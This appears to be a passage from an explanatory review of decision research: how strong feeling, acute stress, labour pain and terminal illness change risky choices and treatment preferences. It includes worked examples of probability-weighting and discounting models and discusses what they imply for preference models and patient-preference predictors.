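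Suppose the amount people pay to avoid a risk equals the weight of its probability multiplied by what they would pay if the outcome were certain. With δ = 1, the ratio of the payment at 99% to the payment at 1% is 99^γ. This ratio is 18 for the cash loss, which gives γ = 0.63, and about 1.43 for the shock, which gives γ = 0.08. A 1% chance then has a weight of 0.05 for cash and 0.41 for the shock, while a 99% chance has weights of 0.95 and 0.59. Two adjustable numbers can always fit two payments, so this calculation doesn't test the theory, but it shows how flat the curve for shocks would have to be if the theory were right.

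The kiss experiment did not replicate. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the research and classes it as failed. In that attempt, part of the Many Labs 2 project (2018), 7,218 people answered the kiss question. When the chance of getting the kiss was 1%, 47% chose it, compared with 51% when it was certain, a small difference in the opposite direction to the original. The original groups of 20 were far too small to give a reliable estimate. Many Labs 2 did not repeat the shock question, so its result casts doubt on the general claim but does not directly test those payments.

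### Drugs and their price in francs

Rottenstreich and Hsee matched affect-rich outcomes with money by using the median price that a pilot group had put on them. But a sum that matches a shock for the median person can be far too high or low for someone else. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, therefore matched the outcomes separately for each person. In the first of their three experiments, 40 students at the University of Basel did four tasks:

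1. They imagined that they were ill and could choose between two equally effective drugs, one of which was certain to cause a side effect. They stated how much extra they would pay for the other drug. They did this for 12 side effects, including fatigue, fever and memory loss.
2. They made 13 choices between two drugs, each with a stated chance of causing one side effect.
3. They made the same 13 choices with each side effect replaced by a loss of the sum they had named for it. Some students did this task before the drug choices.
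4. They rated how upset they would be by each side effect and by each loss of money.

On average, the students rated every side effect as more upsetting than losing the sum they had named to avoid it. Memory loss, for example, scored 9.5 out of 10, while losing the money scored 7.5.

Suppose a student prices fever at 15 Swiss francs and diarrhoea at 20. Drug A has a 15% chance of causing fever, and drug B has a 10% chance of causing diarrhoea. In the money version, A is a 15% chance of losing 15 francs and B is a 10% chance of losing 20. The average loss is 2.25 francs for A and 2.00 for B, so someone who minimizes the average loss chooses B in both versions. Someone who follows the minimax rule, which ignores probabilities and compares only the worst outcomes, chooses A in both.

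The second experiment used pleasant outcomes: 80 students chose between raffles for hotel amenities such as a sea view or a sauna. The rule that ignores probabilities here is maximax, which picks the option with the best possible prize. The third experiment returned to side effects with 96 students. It hid the outcomes and probabilities behind boxes on the screen so the researchers could record which boxes each student opened.

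| Experiment | Choices reversed between versions | Students fitting the average rule: money | Same rule: side effects or amenities | Students fitting the rule that ignores probability: money | Same rule: side effects or amenities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Side effects | 46.4% | 60% | 30% | 5% | 45% |
| Hotel amenities | 36.7% | 94% | 59% | 4% | 39% |
| Side effects, hidden information | 42.6% | 73% | 20% | 21% | 76% |

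Some of these reversals are probably ordinary inconsistency. Such inconsistency could also explain why students chose the option with the better average less often when the outcomes were affect-rich. The rate fell from 61% to 49% in the first experiment, from 84% to 71% in the second and from 72% to 57% in the third. Each drop brought it closer to the 50% expected from guessing.

Pachur and colleagues argue that the reversals are systematic. In 86% to 90% of the reversals where the two rules disagreed, the student had followed the average for money and ignored probability for the affect-rich outcome. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a student who always followed the average for money and chose between drugs at random would produce only reversals of this kind.

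The third experiment is much stronger evidence than the first that the students weren't choosing between drugs purely at random. In the third, 76% of students fitted minimax and 20% fitted the average rule, but about equal numbers should have fitted each rule if they had chosen at random. The first experiment's split was 45% to 30%, among only 40 students.

How often students opened the boxes is evidence that doesn't depend on fitting any rule. When choosing between money gambles, they opened outcome boxes 5.6 times and probability boxes 5.5 times per choice. When choosing between drugs, the figures were 4.5 and 4.0. Probability boxes' share of all openings therefore fell only from 50% to 47%. Students kept looking up the probabilities of side effects, which suggests they still had some use for them.

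### Distorted probabilities or ignored ones

A flatter weighting curve and a rule that ignores probability can both explain why people choose the drug with the milder side effect, and thirteen choices per person were too few to tell the two explanations apart. Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, repeated the procedure with 82 people and 44 pairs of options whose probabilities ranged from 0.3% to 98%. They fitted each person's choices with cumulative prospect theory, a standard model that combines a weighting curve with a curve for the value of outcomes, and compared it with minimax, which ignores probability.

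People chose the same option in the drug and money versions 54.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. However, the researchers designed 40 of the 44 pairs so that prospect theory and minimax would usually predict different choices. Agreement would presumably be much higher for pairs in which one drug is plainly better.

Among participants who saw no prices beside the side effects, prospect theory best described the choices of 95% when the gambles were for money, and minimax best described none. When the gambles involved side effects, prospect theory best described 29% and minimax 31%. For the other 40%, neither model did better than guessing after the researchers penalised the models for their adjustable parameters. Strong feeling may therefore have led some people to ignore probability, but the experiment doesn't support the claim that everyone did.

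The two explanations also overlap, because prospect theory with an almost flat weighting curve predicts nearly the same choices as minimax. The penalty for extra parameters then favours minimax, the simpler rule. Suter and colleagues also tried a model that blends a calculating process with one that ignores probability. The process that ignores probability had more than twice as much weight for side effects as for money, but the blend didn't describe people's choices better than the other two models.

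This difference affects how doctors should present risks. If patients give too much weight to a 1% risk, drawing less attention to the number might help. If they ignore the number, as Pachur and colleagues point out, a doctor should make it more prominent, for instance with a picture showing one affected person among a hundred.

### Can people put a price on memory loss?

All of these comparisons depend on the prices people name, which vary widely. In the experiment by Suter and colleagues, the median price for avoiding a week of memory loss was 100 francs, but the middle 90% of answers ranged from 21 to 15,000 francs. People may disagree this much because they imagine different degrees of memory loss, which isn't a problem when each person's gambles use that person's own prices. The variation matters much more if people can't accurately state how much they dislike a side effect.

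A small error in a stated price can make a student choose differently in the drug and money versions, even if the student weighs probabilities perfectly in both. Suppose the student who priced diarrhoea at 20 francs would really pay 25 to avoid it. Drug B then has an average cost of 2.50 francs, against 2.25 for drug A, so A is the better choice. In the money version, which uses the stated price of 20 francs, B is still better.

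Pachur and colleagues and Suter and colleagues reply by citing a 2013 experiment by Pachur and Galesic in which people gave their prices twice. People with less reliable prices did not show a larger gap between drug and money choices. This answers the concern about random error but not about consistent error, since someone can name the same mistaken price twice. Suter and colleagues add that unreliable prices would not obviously make people look less sensitive to probability.

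They also compared more and less upsetting outcomes of the same type. For money losses, γ was 0.42 when the losses were less upsetting and 0.23 when they were more upsetting. For side effects, the values were 0.29 and 0.22. The money comparison doesn't require converting side effects into money, but the more upsetting losses were also much larger, with a median of 200 francs compared with 15, so the size of the stakes could explain the difference. The record of which boxes people opened is better evidence because it shows reduced attention to probability without using the prices to interpret choices.

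McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, offer a simpler explanation than feeling, which is that people can easily multiply 20 francs by 10% but have no obvious way to multiply diarrhoea by 10%. To test this, Suter and colleagues showed half of their participants each side effect next to the price that the participant had put on it. This changed neither the share of reversals nor how often people chose the drug with the better average, so the lack of a number doesn't seem to be the main cause. Philips, Pachur and colleagues (2025) studied the gap under time pressure in *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?* and concluded that mental overload doesn't seem to be the cause either.

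The participants in Basel only imagined the side effects and losses. In *A shocking experiment*, Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007) had people choose between lotteries over real electric shocks, and estimated a weighting curve similar to those from earlier studies of monetary losses. That is hard to reconcile with the nearly flat curve implied by the $7 and $10 payments. Physiological evidence is more consistent with a flat curve. In a 1975 experiment by Elliott, which Pachur and colleagues cite, people's heart rates while they waited for a shock did not differ between a 50% chance and certainty. Heart rate may be insensitive to the probability of a shock even when people's choices are sensitive to it.

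### A money model applied to side effects

The average parameters that Suter and colleagues estimated show how badly a model fitted to choices about money could predict choices about side effects. In their version of prospect theory, a loss of x francs has the value −x^α, which is multiplied by its decision weight. The weighted values are the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula, where φ is choice consistency. On average, γ was 0.49 for money and 0.34 for side effects without prices, δ was 1.72 and 5.58, α was 0.32 and 0.49, and φ was 7.80 and 3.70.

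The table shows both sets applied to the choice between a 15% chance of fever, priced at 15 francs, and a 10% chance of diarrhoea, priced at 20 francs.

| | Parameters from money choices | Parameters from side-effect choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight of a 15% chance | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Weight of a 10% chance | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Value of A (fever) | −1.01 | −2.85 |
| Value of B (diarrhoea) | −0.96 | −3.15 |
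| Predicted share choosing B | 59% | 25% |

The money model predicts that most people will choose B, while the parameters fitted to drug choices imply that three-quarters will choose A. The change in decision weights is enough to reverse the preference, even with the same value curve. The exact shares are only illustrative because average parameters don't describe any particular person.

Suter and colleagues did not test the money model on the drug choices, so this is a calculation from two fitted models. But the 54.7% agreement between the two versions gives a rough idea of how such a test would turn out. Even a model that predicted all of a person's money choices correctly would predict only 54.7% of their drug choices correctly if it treated each side effect as equivalent to its price.

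The participants were in much the same condition when they chose between drugs as when they chose between sums of money, so the gap is not evidence of a state-dependent preference. Calm people can therefore supply the missing comparisons. But prospect theory normally applies one weighting curve to every outcome, so a model of this kind trained on both drug and money choices will fit a compromise between the curves for the two kinds of choice. Rottenstreich and Hsee suggested that a single curve may work for different amounts of money but not for outcomes that arouse different amounts of feeling.

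Prospect theory predicted choices about side effects less well than choices about money, even when its parameters were fitted separately to each set of choices. Its average penalty per choice was 0.50 for side effects and 0.28 for money, using the penalty that trains reward models, where lower is better and guessing scores 0.69. These experiments tested small models of gambling choices, not chat reward models. Chat reward models may learn more flexible patterns, but they would still need examples of such choices.

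Whether a medical adviser should copy the drug choices depends on why people make them. A patient who overlooks the difference between a 1% and a 10% risk would probably want someone to point it out. But a person who pays $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock may be paying partly to avoid the worry, which is unpleasant even if the shock never comes. That is reasonable, but a model that counts only the shock would classify the payment as a mistake.

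## Gambling choices made under acute stress

The students in Basel were calm when they chose between drugs, and any strong feelings came from the possible side effects. In stress experiments, the gambles are ordinary bets for small sums, but the person choosing has just been through something unpleasant. Because the options stay the same, these experiments directly test whether preferences over money are state-dependent.

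### Cold water and mock interviews

Acute stress triggers a fast release of adrenaline and a slower rise in cortisol, which peaks about 20 to 30 minutes after the stressful event. Researchers measure cortisol in saliva or blood to check that a procedure meant to cause stress has worked, and often ask people how stressed they feel.

In the cold pressor test, people hold a hand or arm in near-freezing water for up to three minutes, while a control group uses warm water. The Trier Social Stress Test makes people afraid of being judged. In *Prolonged Effects of Acute Stress on Decision-Making under Risk* (2016), Yamakawa, Ohira and colleagues gave participants ten minutes to prepare a speech, interviewed them for five minutes in front of a video camera, and then had them do mental arithmetic for another five. The control group read newspapers. Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues note in *No effects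 of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (2024) that the Trier test usually raises cortisol and worsens mood more than cold water does.

### Three reasons for refusing a bet

Someone who refuses an even chance of winning $20 or losing $10 may dislike risk, may care more about losses than about equal gains (loss aversion), or may have chosen carelessly. Most earlier stress studies only counted how often people gambled, which cannot distinguish these reasons. Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues designed an experiment that could distinguish them in *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making* (2016).

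Researchers brought 120 people to a laboratory at New York University twice, about five days apart. On each day, a participant had an even chance of holding an arm in water at 0–4 °C for three minutes or in lukewarm water. Sixty people had one stressful day and one calm day, while the rest had the same treatment twice. About ten minutes after leaving the water, participants began making 150 choices between a 50–50 gamble and a guaranteed amount. Each person started with $30, and the researchers added or subtracted the results of 15 randomly drawn choices. Participants ended each day with a little over $50 on average, plus an hourly wage. The cold water raised participants' cortisol, as measured in saliva samples.

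The fitted model gives a gain of x dollars the value x^ρ and a loss of x dollars the value −λx^ρ. The utility of a gamble is the average value of its two outcomes. The probability of accepting it follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with utilities as the scores and μ as the multiplier for choice consistency. Thirty of the gambles involved no losses, so λ doesn't affect them and they can be used to estimate ρ, the person's attitude to risk. With ρ = 0.92, for example, an even chance of $20 or nothing is worth the same as a certain $9.42. The other 120 could lead to a loss, so they can be used to estimate λ once ρ is known. μ depends on how reliably the person accepts the better gambles and refuses the worse ones.

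| Parameter | Lukewarm water, day 1 | Cold water, day 1 | Range compatible with the data for cold water | Lukewarm water, day 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk attitude (ρ) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 to 0.98 | no clear change |
| Loss aversion (λ) | 2.22 | 2.19 | 1.95 to 2.50 | 2.57 |
| Choice consistency (μ) | 25.9 | 25.8 | 22.1 to 30.4 | 34.3 |

The ranges come from applying the study's 95% intervals for the effect of stress to the day 1 estimates. The lukewarm-water estimates imply that a typical person would risk losing $10 on a coin toss if the possible win were more than about $23.80, compared with about $23.40 after cold water. The data are compatible with a cold-water amount from about $20.70 to $27.10, so the study rules out a large average change in loss aversion but not a modest one.

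Some people's bodies react much more strongly to cold water than others', so Sokol-Hessner and colleagues also fitted a version of the model that used each person's rise in cortisol. The size of this rise was not related to any of the three parameters. Restricting the analysis to the 56 men, whose stress response may be more predictable, gave the same result.

The change between the two days was larger. On the second day, the typical person wanted a possible win of about $27.90 before risking $10, and chose more consistently than on the first. People who had earned little on the first day tended to become more loss-averse on the second. The researchers had also seen loss aversion rise in an earlier experiment. They advise caution about the rise in consistency, which they had not seen in that experiment.

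In *Stress and risk*, Parslow and Rose (2022) preregistered their hypotheses and tested a stronger form of stress on 194 students in Amsterdam. Half went through a group version of the Trier test, with judges in white coats. Everyone then made 20 choices between a safer and a riskier coin toss, and one of those choices counted for real money. The stressed group made 13.2 safe choices on average and the control group 12.7, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.30).

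The researchers had expected stress to make choices noisier, which was reasonable because *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016), a meta-analysis, had found that stress impairs working memory and mental flexibility. They measured noise by counting how often a person went back to the safer option after the riskier one had become more attractive. The stressed students did so 1.6 times on average and the calm students 2.0 times, a difference that could again be due to chance.

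Because a statistically non-significant result may only mean that a study was too small, Parslow and Rose also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The data were 3.9 times as likely if stress had no effect on the number of safe choices as if it had some effect. For noise, the ratio was 3.1. Both results are moderate support for no effect. Only 53% of the stressed students showed a clear rise in cortisol, compared with 70–80% in earlier studies, although the group as a whole did report feeling worse.

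### Why other experiments found an effect

By contrast, Starcke and Brand's 2016 meta-analysis of 32 studies with 1,829 participants found that stressed people make riskier decisions, as Dreyer, Stephen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions*. Stress increased risk-taking by 0.26 standard deviations, a small effect, in tasks where taking risks loses money in the long run, and by 0.01 in other tasks.

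The difference between the two kinds of task suggests that stress may make people worse at working out which option is better. If it simply increased their appetite for risk, the increase should appear in both. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks and must discover that the two with the biggest wins also have losses that outweigh them. *Performance Under Stress* describes an experiment by Preston and colleagues in which stressed people learned this more slowly. Slow learners keep drawing from the bad decks, and a researcher who counts those draws will record a taste for risk. The New York and Amsterdam participants knew all the odds and did not have to learn them, so their results fit the figure of 0.01 quite well.

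Slower learning cannot explain every conflicting result, because results also conflict in experiments that tell participants the odds. Parslow and Rose list 16 earlier studies that used similar methods. Eight found more risk-taking under stress in at least some participants or conditions, and six found more caution. Fifteen found no significant effect in at least one group or condition.

Half of those studies had 75 participants or fewer, which is too few to detect a small effect reliably. If stress increases risk-taking by 0.26 standard deviations, an experiment that splits 75 people into two equal groups has only about a 20% chance of detecting the effect. The estimate must be at least 0.45 to be statistically significant, so the experiments that detect the effect will exaggerate its size. Even with 194 people, the chance is about 44%. The Amsterdam result alone therefore doesn't contradict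 the larger figure in the meta-analysis.

Many of these studies also looked separately at gains and losses, at men and women, or at people with large and small cortisol responses. Even if stress has no effect, a study that makes eight independent comparisons has a 34% chance of finding at least one significant difference. Yamakawa and colleagues, for instance, tested 26 men and found that stress reduced gambling for gains but not for losses, and only when the gamble and the certain amount had the same average payoff. *Acute stress affects risk taking but not ambiguity aversion* (Buckert, Schwieren and colleagues, 2014) found more risk-taking for gains, but only among people whose cortisol had risen. Cortisol responses are not randomly assigned, so these people may differ from the rest in other ways.

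The evidence on sex differences is similarly weak. Several studies found that stress made men bolder and women more cautious, but Cahlíková and Cingl found extra caution only in men with a cortisol response. In Starcke and Brand's data, men took more risks and women fewer after social or mental stress, but the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). Parslow and Rose found that women in Amsterdam also made more safe choices under stress (p = 0.038), but they had not planned that comparison, and its Bayes factor of 1.1 is almost no evidence for or against an effect.

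Timing might matter, because adrenaline and cortisol peak at different moments. The largest of the 16 studies, with 352 people, supports this idea. *Acute stress alters individual risk taking in a time-dependent manner* (Bendahan and colleagues, 2017) tested people immediately after the stress and at 20 and 45 minutes from its onset. According to Parslow and Rose's summary, stress increased risk-taking only in the immediate test. But *Making decisions immediately post-stress* (2025), a brain-imaging study, reports fewer risky choices straight after stressful arithmetic. An earlier experiment by Pabst and colleagues found more cautious choices after 5 and 18 minutes and riskier ones after 28. Starcke and Brand found no significant effect of timing across their studies, so timing may matter in some tasks but does not yet explain the conflicting results.

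Publication bias could also contribute. It usually exaggerates an effect in one direction, because studies that find nothing go unpublished. But if journals are equally likely to publish findings that stress makes people bold or cautious, the same bias will produce contradictory results. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking the link between hormonal fluctuations and risk-taking*, found no signs that researchers had reported only their significant results, but they acknowledge that publication bias remains possible. Their meta-analysis of 66 estimates of the link between cortisol and risk-taking, from 3,933 people, found an average of −0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.09. Some of those studies measured natural cortisol levels without stressing anyone, so the result applies to cortisol, which is only one part of the stress response. It still counts against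 the idea that a rise in cortisol generally makes people bolder.

### Money now or later

Stress could also make people impatient. Psychologists measure impatience by offering a choice between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. A common model gives an amount A after a delay of D days the value

V = A / (1 + kD)

where a higher k means more impatience. If k is 0.02, €40 in 30 days is worth €25 today, and a person will wait for it rather than take €20 now. If k rises to 0.04, the delayed payment is worth only €18.18 and the person takes the €20. A model fitted to patient choices would then predict the wrong option.

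Forbes and colleagues combined 11 experiments with 1,097 participants and found no clear sign that acute stress makes people more impatient. On average, stressed people were more impatient by 0.18 standard deviations, but the 95% interval ran from 0.57 more impatient to 0.20 less. One small study in China had an unusually large effect. Excluding it reduces the average to 0.03 and narrows the interval to between 0.17 more impatient and 0.11 less, so a sizable general effect is unlikely.

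An earlier meta-analysis by Fields and colleagues (2014) linked stress to a moderate or large increase in impatience. Most of its 16 studies did not put anyone under acute stress. Many used questionnaires about stress in people's lives, and those answers may reflect poverty or other hardships that also make it hard to wait for money. Forbes and colleagues included only experiments that caused stress and had an unstressed comparison condition.

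The average effect of stress on impatience is close to zero, but results varied across experiments more than chance would explain. In the largest experiment, with 278 people in Kenya, stress made participants more likely to choose the earlier payment, so some groups may become more impatient under stress. Forbes and colleagues compared men with women, types of stress, and real with imaginary payments, but none of these differences clearly explained the variation.

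### Using a model of calm choices

None of these teams fitted a model to calm choices and then tested its predictions on stressed ones. But the New York estimates suggest that such a model would lose very little accuracy on average. For example, the model might predict a 73% chance that someone accepts a gamble after lukewarm water. If stress changed only choice consistency, the estimated chance after cold water would also be 73%, with a plausible range of 70% to 76%. The rise in consistency on the second day would increase it to 79%. A developer with these data would therefore gain more from recording whether someone had done the task before than whether they were stressed.

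Stress could still change people's choices in opposite directions that cancel out in the average. A model fitted to calm choices would then be wrong about each person. The cortisol analysis would detect these changes only if they increased or decreased with the size of the hormonal response.

The New York and Amsterdam experiments also used only 50–50 gambles. This kept the estimates clean, but the experiments cannot show whether stress changes how people weigh a 1% chance against a 10% one. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Trait Anxiety Leads to “Better” Performance?*, had 57 men place bets at different odds, about half of them after putting a hand in cold water and singing in front of an observer. The stressed men adjusted their bets less to the odds. The sample was small and the study measured many things, so the result needs to be replicated. A model fitted only to bets made by calm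 people could miss such a change entirely. A model meant to predict stressed people's choices should include the change, but a system that advises them should not build it into its advice, because betting heavily at poor odds costs them money.

Mild laboratory stress over small sums does not represent fear for one's life or livelihood. These volunteers, mostly students, knew that the stress would soon end and that a bad gamble would cost them only a few dollars. Someone who may lose a home has no such assurances, and the fear may last for months. Longer exposure to stress hormones can have different effects even without danger. In an experiment that Sokol-Hessner and colleagues cite, giving people cortisol for eight days made them more cautious.

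In the laboratory, the source of stress was also unrelated to the decision. In New York, for example, participants' choices between gambles had no effect on how cold the water was. Forbes and colleagues found no experiments on impatience in which people made choices about the source of their stress, such as pain, as patients often do when choosing a treatment.

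## Treatment choices made before and during pain or serious illness

A woman deciding during labour whether to have anaesthesia is distressed by the same pain it would relieve. Doctors often ask patients about such decisions in advance, while they are comfortable, and may have to rely on the answers once the patients are in pain or unable to speak. The earlier answer serves as a prediction of what the patient will want, and several studies have tested such predictions by asking the same people again.

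### Anaesthesia in childbirth

Christensen-Szalanski (1984), in *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, asked a small group of pregnant women about anaesthesia roughly a month before labour, during early and active labour, and a month after the birth. Their answers were not binding. Before labour, a majority wanted to avoid anaesthesia. Most changed their minds when the pain began, but a month after the birth their preferences had moved back towards avoiding it. Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, adds that no one changed her mind before labour began, and that women who had given birth before changed their minds too.

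The group was too small to show how common such reversals are. Greater randomness in their choices can't by itself explain why most of these women switched to the other option. Inexperience with labour pain also doesn't explain the result well, because experienced mothers switched too. Some women may have learned that their labour was going badly, which would be a good reason to change a plan.

Information can change such preferences even when pain plays no part. In *Impact of Structured Preoperative Counseling on Anaesthesia Preference in Elective Cesarean Delivery*, 53% of 200 women preferred spinal to general anaesthesia before a counselling session, and 88.5% preferred it afterwards. Ninety-three women changed their preference, 82 of them from general to spinal. A model fitted to their first answers would have predicted the second ones badly, but few people would argue that doctors should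 have followed the first answers. The women in labour are a harder case because it is less clear that they had learned anything.

Christensen-Szalanski attributed the reversal to how people discount future outcomes, using the same kind of curve that researchers apply to choices between money now and money later. Suppose a woman values pain relief during labour at 60 points and the benefits of avoiding anaesthesia, which arrive a day later, at 100. She discounts each value by dividing it by one plus the number of days until the outcome arrives. Thirty days before labour, relief is worth 60/31, or 1.9 points, and avoiding anaesthesia is worth 100/32, or 3.1, so she prefers to avoid anaesthesia. During labour, relief is worth the full 60 and avoiding anaesthesia only 50, so she prefers relief, even though her undiscounted values haven't changed.

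With these numbers, the preference reverses twelve hours before the pain starts. Loewenstein objects that if discounting were the cause, at least some women should have changed their minds before labour started, and none did. The objection is reasonable, but an interview a month earlier would miss a reversal that happens in the last half-day. Loewenstein also points out that discounting doesn't explain why people act more impulsively when they are hungry, frightened or in pain.

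### The hot–cold empathy gap

Loewenstein's explanation relies on visceral factors, his term for influences such as hunger, pain, fear and drug craving. These feel good or bad in themselves and change how much a person wants other things. He writes the value of an option as v(x, a, t), where x is what the person gets, a is the strength of the visceral factor and t is the delay. A strong, immediate visceral factor influences a choice more than the person would think desirable. People also give too little weight to visceral factors they will experience in the future. He presents these claims as tentative propositions with some support from existing research.

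Childbirth can illustrate the idea with invented figures. Suppose a woman counts the drawbacks of anaesthesia as 5 points against it, and relief as one point in its favour for each unit of pain. In labour her pain reaches 8, but when she writes her birth plan a month earlier, she imagines it will reach only 4. Anaesthesia therefore scores 1 point lower than going without it when she writes the plan, and 3 points higher in labour. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that she chooses it rises from 27% to 95%. A preference model fitted to thousands of birth plans like hers would predict that these women decline anaesthesia, which would be wrong for about 95% of deliveries.

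This misprediction is a hot–cold empathy gap, in which "hot" means experiencing a strong feeling and "cold" means free of it. A preference can depend on a person's state without creating such a gap. Someone who has just eaten lunch doesn't want dinner, but can predict quite accurately that they will want it at eight o'clock. The gap appears when people forecast the change wrongly, and asking calm people what they would want in pain will then give a preference model the wrong answer.

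Conversely, people who are in pain or afraid tend to overestimate how long their current desires will last. People make similar errors when judging others, so a doctor who feels fine may underestimate a patient's pain and give too little relief. A calm rater who judges what a frightened stranger needs to hear is in a similar position, although none of this research involved raters or reward models.

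### Will to live in the last weeks

*Will to live in the terminally ill* (Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues, 1999) tracked how strongly cancer patients in palliative care wanted to live. Of 585 patients admitted, 168 were well enough to take part and agreed to. They marked the strength of their will to live on a 100 mm line twice a day throughout their stay.

The median change was small, below 10 mm, whether the researchers compared ratings 12 hours or 30 days apart. But each patient's largest change averaged 33 mm over 12 hours, 49 mm over a week and 68 mm over 30 days. When their ratings were lowest, some patients might have answered a question about life-prolonging treatment very differently than they would have the day before.

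Measurement error inflates the largest changes. Suppose a patient's will to live never changes, but each mark on the line is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 7 mm. Two marks will typically differ by about 7 mm, and the largest of 30 such differences will be about 23 mm. Error could therefore account for a good part of the 33 mm change over half a day. The 68 mm change over a month is harder to explain this way, because a patient has fewer pairs of ratings a month apart than half a day apart, so error alone should make the largest monthly change smaller. However, only patients who stayed that long could supply those pairs, and they may differ from the others.

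The four main predictors of patients' will-to-live ratings were depression, anxiety, shortness of breath and general well-being, and their relative importance changed over time. Including how anxious or breathless a dying patient was when asked would therefore improve a model of the patient's wishes. These associations don't show what causes what, since losing the will to live could also make someone depressed.

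In a more recent study, *Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases*, Julião, Antunes and colleagues (2025) recruited 107 hospital patients in Portugal and Spain, followed them day by day for a month, and fitted a straight line to each patient's ratings of their will to live. Will to live stayed high in 54%, moderate in 17% and low in 4%, while it declined in 22% and grew in 3%. These figures are more reassuring than the earlier ones, partly because a straight line smooths over short swings, so a patient who despaired every other evening could still count as stable. Patients also filled in only 69% of the requested ratings, and they may have skipped more of them on days when they felt worse.

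### How long advance preferences last

Neither study included questions about particular treatments. People record those choices in an advance directive, which states which treatments they would accept or refuse if they became unable to decide. A directive is useful only if the preferences in it last until it is needed.

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the evidence on this assumption, and reviews from that period generally supported it. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 later studies with 5,711 patients and reached the opposite conclusion. In ten of those studies, at least half the patients changed a goal or preference. Murali and colleagues argue that the older reviews relied on studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart.

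But their measure makes instability look high. They counted a patient as unstable after a single change, and where a study reported several figures, they used the highest. Among the 15 better-quality studies, each additional assessment was associated with a 7-percentage-point rise in the share of patients counted as unstable. Inconsistent answers would produce such a rise even if nobody's preferences changed. The table shows what happens if every patient has a fixed preference between two options but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.

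| Times asked | Patients who appear to change at least once |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 7 | 52% |

The studies in the review asked patients about their treatment preferences between two and seven times. When patients are asked seven times, random variation in their answers could be enough to make half of them appear to have unstable preferences.

*The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer* found changes close to those expected from a 10% error rate in patients' answers. At the start, 55 of 104 patients preferred life-prolonging care and 49 preferred comfort care. One month later, 19% gave a different answer, close to the table's 18%. Over up to three months, 32% changed their answer at least once, compared with about 28% expected from the same error rate and the study's follow-up numbers. Patients changed in both directions, as they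 would if the changes were mostly noise.

Yet noise does not explain all of the changes, because how patients initially described their health predicted whether their preference would stay the same. In another study in the review, patients who felt hopeless were more likely to move towards quality of life and away from extending life. A second found that psychologically distressed patients were more likely to change where they wanted to die, some to home and others to an institution. In a third, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to shift towards aggressive treatment. That shift has to do with information as much as emotion, and a doctor could try to correct the misunderstanding.

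Because the changes go in different directions, a developer couldn't correct a model of calm preferences by adding one fixed adjustment for distress. Age and sex would not help identify the patients who will change, since none of the nine studies in the review that examined age found a link, and neither did any of the eight that examined sex.

Some care preferences are more stable than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* tracked how important six aims of care were to frail older people over 24 weeks. The importance of comfort stayed the same for 86% of them, but the importance of extending life did so for only 61%. A directive that says "keep me comfortable" is therefore probably a safer guide than one that says "keep me alive", although it leaves more decisions open, such as whether to use a ventilator.

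### Predicting the wishes of patients who cannot answer

When an unconscious patient has left no directive, doctors usually ask relatives what the patient would have wanted. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in various imagined illnesses, and relatives or other stand-ins tried to predict their answers. The stand-ins were right 68% of the time. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right 50% of the time.

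Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Use of a Patient Preference Predictor to Help Make Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Patients*, proposed surveying many people about which treatments they would want if they became incapacitated, and recording characteristics such as age and sex. A preference model would then use an incapacitated patient's characteristics to estimate which treatment that person would choose.

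Even a very crude model, which predicts that every patient will make the group's most common choice, does about as well as the surrogates patients choose for themselves. *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-Sustaining Treatment Choices as Well as Patients' Chosen Surrogates Do* (Smucker, Houts and colleagues, 2000) compared both kinds of prediction with older patients' own choices. The result is stronger evidence that the surrogates' task is hard than that the model is good. If 70% of people refuse a treatment, a model that always predicts refusal is right 70% of the time, but it is wrong about everyone who wants the treatment.

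Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to capture those individual differences in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They would train a language model on material such as the patient's messages, social media posts and medical records, then use it to predict what the patient would want. They argue that this is feasible and ethically desirable, but they give no accuracy figure to compare with the relatives' 68%. A fair comparison would test how well the personalised model, the group's most common answer and the relatives each predict the same patients' answers. Personal writing might improve predictions a lot, or it might add very little, since most people rarely write about treatments such as ventilation.

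Patients in these tests are well enough to fill in a questionnaire and only imagine the illness. Even a high score therefore shows only that a relative or a model can predict what patients say they would choose while they are calm. The empathy gap gives a reason to doubt that these stated choices match what the patients would want when ill.

The month-to-month results for advanced cancer allow a rough estimate of the difference. Suppose a model matches 80% of patients' first statements, and 19% of patients give the other answer a month later. If the model's errors are unrelated to those changes, it will match the later answer in

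0.80 × 0.81 + 0.20 × 0.19 = 69%

of cases. For relatives who match 68% of first statements, the figure falls to 61%. A perfect copy of every first statement would match only 81%. Some of this loss is noise that no model could predict, but a test that uses only the first statement cannot show any of it.

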